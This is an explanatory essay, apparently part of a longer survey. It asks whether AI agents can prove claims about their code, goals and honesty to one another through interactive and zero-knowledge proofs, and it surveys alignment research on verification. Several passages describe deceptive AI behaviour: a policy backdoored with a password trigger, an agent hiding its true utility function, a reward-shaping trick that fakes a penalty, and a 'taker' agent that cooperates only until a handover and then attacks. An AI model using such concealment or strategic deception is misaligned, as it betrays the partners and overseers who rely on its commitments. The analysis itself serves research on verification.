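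Picture the calculation as a circuit of simple gates arranged in layers, with each layer using only the results of the one below. The *size* S is the total number of gates, and the *depth* d is the number of layers. For an input of length n, the main theorem gives these costs:

- the prover's time is at most a fixed power of S;
- the verifier's time is n times a fixed power of d and log S;
- the length of the conversation is d times a fixed power of log S.

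Since log S is roughly the number of digits in S, a calculation can become much larger while adding little to the verifier's work, provided it doesn't become much deeper. A false claim passes one run with probability at most ½, so thirty runs bring the chance of accepting it below one in a billion.

The protocol starts with the prover's claim about the output. Each gate's value depends on gates in the layer below, so the parties can write a claim about one layer as a sum over the layer below and run the sum-check protocol on it. This leaves a claim about the lower layer at randomly chosen points. They repeat this down to the input, which the verifier has, so it can check the last claim itself.

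The prover can do this in a feasible amount of time because each sum runs over the gates in a layer, whereas the earlier sum ran over every possible input to the program. Twenty bits are enough to label a million gates. In earlier interactive proofs, the prover needed more than polynomial time even for quite simple calculations.

The theorem is most useful for calculations that many processors could finish quickly in parallel, such as multiplying matrices or finding out whether a network contains a route between two points. It doesn't help with a long chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the last, because the circuit's depth is then almost as great as its size. The circuit also has to follow a regular pattern that a small program can describe, because otherwise the verifier would have to read all of it. Another version handles irregular circuits, but the verifier has to do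 some slow preparation in advance.

"Given these observations, my policy chooses this action" can be a claim of the right kind if the policy takes few layers to compute. "My policy never defects" is not, because the prover would have too much to compute. A circuit for it could contain one copy of the policy for each possible input and combine the answers at the end. With 300 input bits, combining the answers adds only about 300 layers, so the verifier's work would still be manageable, but the prover would have to evaluate 2³⁰⁰ copies of the policy.

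A prover can sometimes avoid the work because it knows something the verifier doesn't. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* gives the example of a prover that already has a witness. For a universal claim, the witness could be an ordinary mathematical proof. One sentence can explain why the treaty program in the previous section never defects, and the explanation would be just as short if the program had 300 other inputs. An agent that designs its code around such an explanation may be able to prove a universal claim with little computation, while an agent whose policy is peaceful but wasn't designed this way may not.

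### The dispute outside mathematics

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the principle holds more widely. They mostly argue about whether people could hand safety research to AI systems and check the results, but the same arguments apply to an agent checking another agent.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that checking work is easier than producing it. He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also cited academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours or more, and reviewing it takes about twelve. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the top-rated papers.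 Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the point more strongly the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that humans could verify what a powerful AI proposed.

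In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that checking only seems easier than producing as a general rule because people have the wrong examples in mind. He points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is no surprise that checking is easier there. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

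A commenter replied that a customer who asks for a program that stops can reject one whose behaviour is unclear. Another pointed out that "verify" can mean deciding whether a program has some property, which may be impossible, or checking a proof that it does, which can be easy. This distinction seems to me the right one for two agents, since the agent that wants to be believed can be required to supply the proof.

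Wentworth's objection is more convincing for claims that something is absent. In the same discussion, a defender of the principle argued that people can usually recognise a security flaw in a program once someone shows it to them. Someone else answered that this doesn't help much with the claim that no flaws are left. That claim, like the claim that a program never defects, may have no short witness. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking that the site has no security holes would take longer.

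In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies his view to ordinary purchases. He thinks most of the things in his house are worse than they could be in ways he never noticed, and that the makers have little reason to fix faults buyers don't see. He also can't write a formula for which refrigerator is best for him. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one of them was, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct. A comment on the post adds that one essential property that is hard to verify is enough to block delegation, however many others are easy to verify.

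Leike allows for exceptions. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether encrypted data is a picture of a dog. He also warns that something an adversary designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than an honest attempt. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it. A critic in the discussion of another of Leike's essays, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argues that selecting the work that looks best to a reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer.

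Much of the disagreement is about how often a check can acceptably fail. A company can tolerate reviewers who miss some bad work, because it can usually recover from a mistake. An agent about to hand everything it owns to a merged successor needs something closer to certainty, and peer review and product testing are far less reliable than that.

### Trusting a proof from an untrusted author

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that formal proof can provide this certainty. Even a very intelligent AI can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem, so people can check its proof without knowing what it wants. Finding a proof may mean searching exponentially many possibilities. But the proof checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in a form that machines can check, is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

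This also gives an agent a way to prove a universal claim about hidden code. The agent finds an ordinary formal proof that its code never defects. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows code that opens its published commitment and a valid formal proof that this code never defects. The formal proof is part of the witness and a small program can check it, so the claim is in NP however many inputs the code accepts.

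The agent still has to find the formal proof, and there may not be one of a reasonable length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people certify will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. They would have AI systems discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as conventional code with a proof attached.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument covers whether the theorem is true, but not whether it is the theorem the verifier needed. A dishonest agent could offer a valid proof of a statement with a gap that benefits the agent. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification, the exact statement of what the code must do, whereas two agents would have to agree on one.

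### When the prover is more capable

An interactive proof is sound against every prover, however capable, a property cryptographers call *statistical soundness*. In the sum-check protocol, even a superintelligent liar has no better odds than the bound given earlier, because it can't predict which random number the verifier will pick next.

Interactive proofs are attractive when one party is much more capable than the other. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses them to model a weak, trusted AI that checks the work of a powerful, untrusted one. But the guarantee covers only the protocol, and a more capable prover may find it easier to attack the verifier's equipment. If it can predict or influence the verifier's random numbers, it can cheat in every protocol described so far.

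An argument gives less protection, because it relies on some problem being too hard for the prover. If an agent can't solve the problem, that is some evidence that an equal can't either, but the equal may have found a method and kept it secret, or may have different hardware. For instance, Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could quickly compute the exponents a prover needs to cheat with the g-and-h commitments in the previous section.

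With encryption-based commitments, the risk falls on the prover's secret instead, because a more capable verifier might break the encryption. In a live exchange, this risk lasts longer than the risk of cheating. A prover that learns to break the assumption a year later is too late to cheat, but a verifier can record the messages and wait, so an assumption that protects secrecy has to hold for as long as the secret matters. An agent that expects its partner to become much more capable therefore has reason to prefer unconditional secrecy. But if the agent uses one commitment to its code for years, as in the scheme at the end of the previous section, its partner has to rely on the assumption that prevents cheating for just as long.

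Some claims allow both guarantees without any assumption. One is the claim that a number isn't a square, which the corrected coin game proves. NP-complete claims, which include general claims about hidden programs, are thought not to allow both. Lance Fortnow gave the main reason in 1987. Zero knowledge requires a simulator that can forge conversations about true claims. If the claim is false and soundness is unconditional, either the verifier would reject the simulator's forgeries or the verifier's questions in them aren't random. A second prover could demonstrate this defect and so prove that the claim is false. There would then be short interactive proofs that a graph has no three-colouring, and complexity theorists have strong reasons to doubt that these exist in general. With a single prover, one side therefore has to accept a hardness assumption.

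### Questioning two provers separately

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson found a way around this in 1988 by adding a second prover. The two provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. Ben-Or and his co-authors proved that, with two such provers, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof in which soundness and secrecy both hold against unlimited computing power.

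They do it with a different kind of commitment. In a simplified version, all arithmetic uses remainders modulo a prime, and the provers share a secret random number w. To let them commit to a number b, the verifier sends the first prover a random number a, and the first prover replies with

c = w + a·b.

To open the commitment, the second prover, which has not seen a, reveals b and w, and the verifier checks the equation.

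With the prime 23, suppose w = 9, a = 5 and b = 1, so that c = 14. Since w was random, every value of c was equally likely whatever b was, so the verifier learns nothing about b from seeing 14. To open the commitment as 1, the second prover has to give w = 9, and to open it as 0, it has to give w = 14. The answers differ by a, so a prover that could give both would know a. The second prover can only guess a, and with a prime of about 2.1 billion it almost never guesses right.

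The three-colouring protocol works with these commitments too. The first prover commits to the shuffled colours, using a fresh w and a for each point, and the second opens the commitments for the two ends of the edge the verifier picks. No amount of computing lets the provers change a committed colour or the verifier see an unopened one.

Questioning two provers separately also extends what a verifier can check. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's comparison of protocols, the limit is PSPACE, the class in Shamir's theorem, with one prover and NEXP with two. NEXP includes claims whose witnesses may be exponentially long, so an honest prover could still need an infeasible amount of time to prove them.

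An AI agent could supply both provers by copying itself, but the verifier would need to be sure that the copies can't communicate. If they are 300 kilometres apart, a signal at the speed of light takes a millisecond to travel between them. A verifier with a trusted device beside each copy could question both at the same moment and accept only answers that arrive within half a millisecond. The verifier would have to know where the copies really are, because a second copy running next to the first could learn the value a in time to open the commitments either way. The agent would also have to keep its secret safe in two places.

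## Which claims about goals can be stated exactly enough to prove?

"This graph has a three-colouring" and "this program defects on some input" are exact claims, each either true or false. "I mean you no harm" isn't exact in this way, so an agent can't prove it until somebody turns it into a specification.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, use a general form for claims about hidden data that also suits claims about hidden goals:

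there is a secret s such that D(x, s) = 1.

Here x is the public part of the claim, such as a commitment to the agent's code. The secret s is the witness, and D is a test that outputs 1 if s supports the claim. If D is an ordinary program that finishes in a reasonable time, the claim is in NP and has a zero-knowledge proof. For claims about goals, the hard part is usually writing D, and a proof is only as useful as D is. The claims below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

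### Single outputs and error rates

The easiest claim is that the committed program gave a particular output on a particular input. If C is the commitment and π is the policy, the specification is

C opens to π, and π(x) = y.

The witness is again the committed code and the random numbers used to commit to it. Nobody has to define good behaviour, so the two agents have little to argue about.

Claims about a model's output may need to allow some variation, because a large model doesn't always produce the same text twice. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent rerun its declared model on a recorded input, then prove that the old and new outputs match to at least an agreed degree, without revealing the outputs or the prompt. This proves only that the prover has two texts that match to that degree. If the agent does the rerun itself, something else has to show that the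 second text came from the declared model.

A proof about one output leaves every other output open. A broader claim covers many inputs but tolerates some failures. Let B(x, y) = 1 mean that y is a bad response to x, and let Q be a probability distribution over inputs. The claim is that

Pr(B(x, π(x)) = 1) ≤ ε when x is drawn from Q.

The witness is again the code, perhaps with evidence about its failures. The agents now have to agree on what counts as bad, which inputs are likely and how many failures to accept. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which a company's AI agents prove facts about private data to one another, such as that a client's order is within a limit. A governance team writes and signs the tests. If agents could write their own tests, a compromised agent would register a very loose one, such as a limit of 2³¹,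 and then comply with it. Two independent agents have no governance team, so each has to accept the test before it can rely on the proof.

A program with a low error rate can also hide a backdoor. Suppose a program cooperates unless it receives one particular 100-bit password. If Q makes all 100-bit messages equally likely, the program's error rate is about 1 in 10³⁰, which is below any ε the partner is likely to ask for. Yet anyone who knows the password can make the program defect. An error rate is therefore much less informative when someone chooses the inputs than when they arise by chance.

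### Every input in a bounded set

To rule out the password, the agent can claim that it never misbehaves on any input in a set S:

for every x in S, B(x, π(x)) = 0.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) discusses claims of this kind. It assumes a *judge function*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so a computer could run it on every input in turn and apply the judge function to each result. Unless the inputs are very short, though, proving the claim would require a formal proof about the agent's code, as described in the previous section.

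Melo and colleagues also suggest putting the judge function inside the program, which is less demanding. The program runs the judge function on each output before releasing it, and sends a harmless default answer instead if the output fails. The combined program therefore passes the judge function on every input, however complicated its network is. An agent could commit to such a program and prove that the committed code runs every output through the agreed judge function. The network and any objectives it has would stay hidden.

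The proof does not establish whether the judge function catches what the partner cares about. A function that evaluates one output at a time may miss a betrayal spread over a hundred innocent-looking messages. Melo and colleagues point out that someone can also get misaligned results from a safe model by translating a request into a form the model accepts and then translating the answer back. They consider defining the judge function the main practical difficulty.

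An AI agent usually runs its network in a loop, feeding earlier outputs back in. Each pass through the network always ends, but the loop may run forever, so the judge function may never receive a final output to check. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, though they accept that this limits what the agent can do over time.

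### Rice's theorem and the choice of design

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to agents with no bound on their inputs or running time. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and defect if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program never defects if and only if the conjecture is true, so a general method for detecting defectors would also have to settle it.

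The proof of the theorem generalises this trick. For any program M and input i, we can build a new program that runs M on i and then defects if M finishes. A method for deciding whether the new program ever defects would also decide whether M ever finishes on i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. Melo and colleagues give a version in which an AI runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it.

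The theorem applies only to methods that work for every program. A partner needs to be convinced about just one program, and the agent may be able to choose which one. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, along with ways of combining them that preserve it. Infinitely many programs can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Many harmless programs are not built this way, however, and a peaceful agent with a different design would have to rebuild itself, or build a successor, to get a certificate.

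Similarly, the filter works because Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as whether its code ends with a particular filter. A computer can often answer these questions by checking the code. An agent can therefore prove a simple fact about its code that implies a fact about its behaviour, even though no general method could decide that behavioural fact for all programs.

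Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting AI systems to finite machines that halt doesn't solve the verification problem. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle, but in the worst case it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Checking a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. This is a good argument against a universal checker, but a weaker one against two agents proving things to each other, because each needs a certificate for only one system, and that system's owner can design it to have one.

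It is much less clear whether capable agents can use such a design, since they may be neural networks. When Joey Marcellino raised this doubt on LessWrong, the only reply was a guess that superintelligences won't be neural networks once they are deep into an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement.

### An acceptable utility function

The claims so far are about behaviour. One proposal from the forum debate is about goals directly. The agents agree on a set A of acceptable utility functions, for instance those that comply with a rule against harming humans, and each proves that its own function is in the set:

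C opens to U, and U is in A.

The witness is the utility function and the random numbers in the commitment. If the function is a short list of numbers, the cryptography is easy. Suppose one of the numbers, v, is the score the agent gives to some outcome, and the rule is that v must not exceed a cap. Gopalakrishna's system uses *Pedersen commitments*, which have the form

C = vG + rH,

where r is a random number and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. Anyone can subtract C from cap·G. The result is (cap − v)G − rH, which is a commitment to cap − v. The prover then only has to show that this hidden number isn't negative, which it does by proving that the number fits in an agreed number of binary digits. For 32-bit numbers, Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to make the proof and 1 millisecond to check it on one ordinary virtual processor.

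Choosing the set takes more care. Adding a constant to every score in a utility function, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change what the agent prefers. A rule that "the score for your destruction must be below zero" is therefore useless, because an agent can comply by subtracting a large enough number from every score, without changing its behaviour. A meaningful rule has to compare outcomes, for example by requiring that your destruction never scores higher than your survival, other things being equal. Unless the utility function has a simple structure, proving compliance means proving another universal claim, about every combination of those other things.

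The agents have to choose the set of functions together, since either one alone would choose a set to fit its own goals. They also face a trade-off between secrecy and reassurance. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the claim being proved, so an agent that proves its function is one of only two nearly gives it away. Proving that the function belongs to a huge set reveals little, but it may not reassure the partner much either.

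An even bigger gap is that the agent could commit to a benign utility function and never use it. A neural network may not contain anything that corresponds to a utility function. The proof is most useful for an agent with a modular design, in which a publicly known planning program takes a utility function as a separate part. Such an agent can prove that its committed code is this planner running with the committed function. Even then, an agent that places no value on destroying its partner might do so to get the partner's raw materials.

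### A successor with two hidden parents

In a value merger, the parents want to know that the successor pursues the agreed mixture of their utility functions, U₁ and U₂. With modular designs and a public weight w, the claim is:

C₁ opens to U₁, C₂ opens to U₂, and the successor's code is the agreed planner with w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂ plugged in.

The weighted sum is the easy part, because Pedersen commitments can be added together. If w = 0.6, anyone can calculate 6C₁ + 4C₂ from the parents' commitments for a given outcome. The result is a commitment to ten times the successor's score for that outcome, and calculating it reveals neither parent's score.

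The witness is harder to handle because each parent has only half of it. They could give both halves to the successor and have it produce the proof, or they could produce the proof jointly using secure multiparty computation. They also have to agree on a planner, because "the successor maximises U" literally means that it never picks an action when a better one is available, and no practical planner can guarantee this in a complicated world.

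They also need a common scale. If the paperclip AI multiplies all its scores by ten before committing to them, its preferences stay the same, but the 60-40 weighting becomes 600 to 40, which gives it about 94% of the weight. The parents could agree that the worst outcome on some list scores 0 and the best scores 1, and each could prove that its hidden scores follow this rule.

These checks don't show that the committed functions are the parents' real ones. The thumbtack AI in the first section gained about 8 points by hiding its liking for paperclips. It could commit to the false utility function and pass every check described here, because they all take the committed function as given.

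### Cooperation on a condition

An agent may want to promise that it will cooperate if the other's program has some property P. Taken literally, this requires the agent to work out whether an arbitrary program has P, which Rice's theorem often makes impossible. A more practical version makes the other side supply the proof:

for every commitment c and every message m, if m is a valid proof that the program in c has property P, then π(c, m) = cooperate.

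For the claim that an agent cooperates with any partner that proves it has property P, the witness is the agent's code and a formal proof that the code behaves this way. That proof may be short if the code runs a proof checker and cooperates whenever the checker accepts. The two agents have to agree on P and the rules of proof. The proof doesn't establish how the agent treats partners that fail the check, including one that has P but can't prove it. P may also refer to the first agent's own behavior, as in "cooperates with programs like mine", and whether the two programs end up cooperating is then a question of game theory.

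### Measuring goals from behaviour

Researchers have tried to define goals in terms of behaviour for agents without a written utility function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

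In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They model a cheese-seeker with an adjustable level of competence, β, that chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The mouse's score is

MEG = max over β of (average log-probability the model gives to the mouse's moves) − log(1/2).

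The last term is the log-probability from guessing at random between two moves. The best fit is β = log 2, which makes the model also choose the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

This can yield a checkable claim in a small, known environment. An agent that wants to prove that its score is *at least* 0.19 can use β as part of the witness, because any value of β gives a lower bound. A worried partner would usually prefer a proof that the score is *at most* some small number, for example to show that the agent is not pursuing the partner's destruction. This is also feasible for one named utility function, because the quantity being maximised has a single peak and the prover can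 show that it has found that peak. But if the agent might be pursuing any of a large class of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm guarantees only a lower bound. It is therefore easier for an agent to prove that it is pursuing a goal than to prove that it is not.

The score can also mislead. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, since its behaviour is just as predictable. An agent with a high score for "your survival" may therefore be trying to kill you. MacDermott and colleagues mention an easy fix, giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. Choosing what to measure is harder, because a low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right variable. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different situations.

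MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares and warn that calculating it may be intractable in larger settings. It also requires running various policies in the environment of interest, which two agents worried about a future war can't easily do.

### Testing for intention

A partner may care less about how goal-directed an agent is than about why it did a particular thing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

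Roughly, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcome fixed as it would be under π.

A further condition excludes side effects by requiring the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs and utility function, which the partner doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which an observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains from the change.

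They tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple". By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In a more troublesome case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, the new wording may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

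An agent could prove that its committed model gave these outputs to these prompts, since this only requires proving the easiest claim twice. Inferring an intention from those outputs also requires assuming that the agent adapts almost optimally and that the observer's causal model matches the agent's own, and the proof would cover neither assumption.

### "I am honest"

Ward and others have also defined deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definition, under which agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S doesn't believe it. They also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition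 was false.

The paper's example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, and T then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending and would get only 1 by retreating. When it defends, it deceives T, which acts as though S were strong. A weak S would retreat if it were sure that T wouldn't attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

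Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception in every possible setting of a game. Their war game has two settings, and their other game has six. So for a small, fully described game, the claim "this policy doesn't deceive" can be checked, and an agent could prove it without revealing the policy. The checker also needs a named proposition, an alternative policy for comparison, and the policy of the agent that might be deceived. To get this proof, that agent would have to disclose how it makes decisions or accept a proof about a model of itself. General honesty would mean passing the check for every proposition in every situation, and nobody has listed them all.

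The definition is also hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can reasonably guess an animal's drives, but are often unsure of a language model's goals and beliefs. This makes it hard to tell whether a false statement is a lie. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without referring to the system's mental states, as any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives.

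*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) uses a narrower test, in which a judge model compares an agent's final report to its user with a full record of what the agent did. An agent could prove that a published judge model found no conflict between the two while keeping the record secret as the witness. Whoever chose the judge model would in effect have defined honesty. The proof would not show that the judge model was right, that the record was complete, or that the agent is honest about anything else.

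If the judge is a person or an institution, its judgment can't be part of an ordinary test program. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some claims that depend on such a judge have no zero-knowledge proof. Their argument uses a table with 2^m rows of m random bits each. The judge will reveal any entry on request. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the witness is the label of that row.

A liar can pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros, and send the messages an honest prover would send if it were. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the judge about that row. So if the verifier reliably detects liars, it must be able to use the messages to find the right row. It can then do the same with an honest prover's messages, which reveals the secret. For an agent that claims to be honest, the corresponding question to the judge would be "is the agent with this code honest?",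 which requires the code. Real judgments are more regular than random bits, so the result may not apply to particular claims.

Chiesa and colleagues also show a way around it. If the judge signs each answer cryptographically, the agent can submit its code to the judge in private, then prove to its partner that it has a validly signed verdict on the committed code. However, the judge sees all of the code, and both sides have to trust the judge. Two agents with no authority above them might not have a judge they both trust.

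### "I care about you" and "I will keep these values"

An agent's claim to care about a partner could mean that its utility function gives positive weight to the partner's, that it scores highly on goal-directedness towards the partner's welfare, or that it never takes certain harmful actions. An agent could satisfy any one of these without the others, so the partner would have to choose which specification to use. If it chose the first, it would also have to supply its own utility function, at least as a cryptographic commitment.

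Proving that an agent will keep the same values is difficult for a more technical reason. Gumbau Mezquita considers programs that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule and shows that, for a large class of rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of staying safe after a rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

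This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which applies only to rewriting rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. An agent could instead install a new version only after finding a formal proof that the new version is safe and follows the same rule. If the first version is safe and the axioms behind the proofs are true, every later version is safe too. However, the agent must reject any harmless improvement for which it can't find such a proof.

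An agent with this design could prove that it will keep any property both sides can state exactly, but "these values" may not be one. If a paperclip AI learns new physics, it may have to decide again what counts as a paperclip, and a formula written in terms of the old physics may not determine whether the new definition keeps the old value or replaces it.

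## Does proving how an agent behaves establish what it wants?

Most claims that an agent could realistically prove are about its behaviour, such as which action its committed policy takes on every input in some set. A partner might hope to work out the agent's objective from enough of these proofs.

Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a *reward function* scores each step a program takes, and the program tries to get the highest total. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a point on the next step is worth 0.9 points now, and a point on the step after that is worth 0.81. The discounted total serves as the program's utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function.

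Proving how an agent behaves rarely establishes a single objective. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found a large set of them. The set always includes a reward function that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Watching the agent for longer doesn't solve the problem. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the reward function remains ambiguous even to an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

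### Rewards that cancel out

Some of the ambiguity is only bookkeeping. Besides the rescaling mentioned in the previous section, Ng, Harada and Russell found a less obvious change that leaves the best policy the same, *potential-based shaping*, which they described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward R for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ with

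R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel out over time, so they don't favour one course of action over another. The paper also shows that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change other than rescaling and shaping may alter the best policy.

Shaping could help a dishonest agent. Suppose its reward function is indifferent to whether its partner exists. Let Φ be −40 in every state where the partner is gone and 0 in every other state, with γ = 0.9. The step that destroys the partner now costs the agent 0.9 × 40 = 36 points. But on every later step the agent gains −36 + 40 = 4 points, and the discounted value of those gains is

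4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 4 × 9 = 36.

The agent could truthfully prove that its reward function deducts 36 points for destroying the partner and still not care whether it does so, because it gets all 36 points back. A rule about acceptable utility functions therefore has to compare whole futures, since an agent can give a single step almost any score.

### What a policy leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how ambiguous an agent's reward function remains given different kinds of evidence. A complete list of an agent's optimal actions shows which action it ranks first in each state, but not by how much. An agent that prefers peace to war by one point may act just like one that prefers it by a thousand.

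An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known formula, an observer can infer from its error rates how much it cares about each choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward function up to shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Cao and colleagues resolve much of the ambiguity for agents that have an incentive to keep their choices somewhat random. An agent could prove its exact action probabilities in zero knowledge, but the partner would still need a reason to believe that those probabilities follow the formula.

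The other kind of change leaves an important gap because it involves rewards for results that can't happen. Such a reward doesn't affect any action's expected reward, so it can be any number. While a partner can retaliate, "I attacked and nothing happened to me" is one of these impossible results.

The evidence is weaker still if it covers only the states that an optimal agent visits. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in other states are almost unconstrained. They only have to be low enough, or require the agent to give up enough reward on the way, that it has no reason to leave its usual path.

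### Cooperation until the handover

Suppose an agent and its partner have agreed to split 100 units of matter equally, and the partner will eventually hand all its resources to the agent to manage for both of them. At each stage the agent can cooperate or attack. Write (a, b) for an outcome in which a units serve the agent's purposes and b units serve the partner's, with the rest lost in fighting. The agent has one of two utility functions:

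- the sharer's, which is the smaller of a and b;
- the taker's, which is just a.

| Partner's position | Outcome if the agent cooperates | Outcome if it attacks | Sharer's scores | Taker's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | (50, 50) | (20, 10) | 50 or 10 | 50 or 20 |
| Half strength | (50, 50) | (40, 5) | 50 or 5 | 50 or 40 |
| Has handed over everything | (50, 50) | (100, 0) | 50 or 0 | 50 or 100 |

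In the last two columns, the first score is for cooperating and the second is for attacking. Cooperating scores higher under both utility functions in the first two rows, where the partner can still retaliate. In the third row, the sharer cooperates and the taker attacks. A taker that looks ahead is even more cooperative at first, because cooperating brings it closer to the handover, when it can take all 100 units.

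Suppose the agent proves, with no chance of error, that its committed policy cooperates in every state where the partner can retaliate. A sharer and a taker can both supply this proof, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them. A partner that initially thought the two equally likely should still expect 25 units on average from a handover, half of what it was promised.

Extending the proof to more states in which the partner is armed won't help. Skalse and colleagues consider an observer who learns a reward function in one environment and applies it in another, where some actions have different consequences. They prove that whatever rewards those actions have in the new environment, some reward function matches those rewards and still fits all the behaviour in the old one. The handover changes consequences in this way, because an attack that used to bring retaliation now brings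 100 units. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on the state an action leads to, as they would for an agent that cares about consequences.

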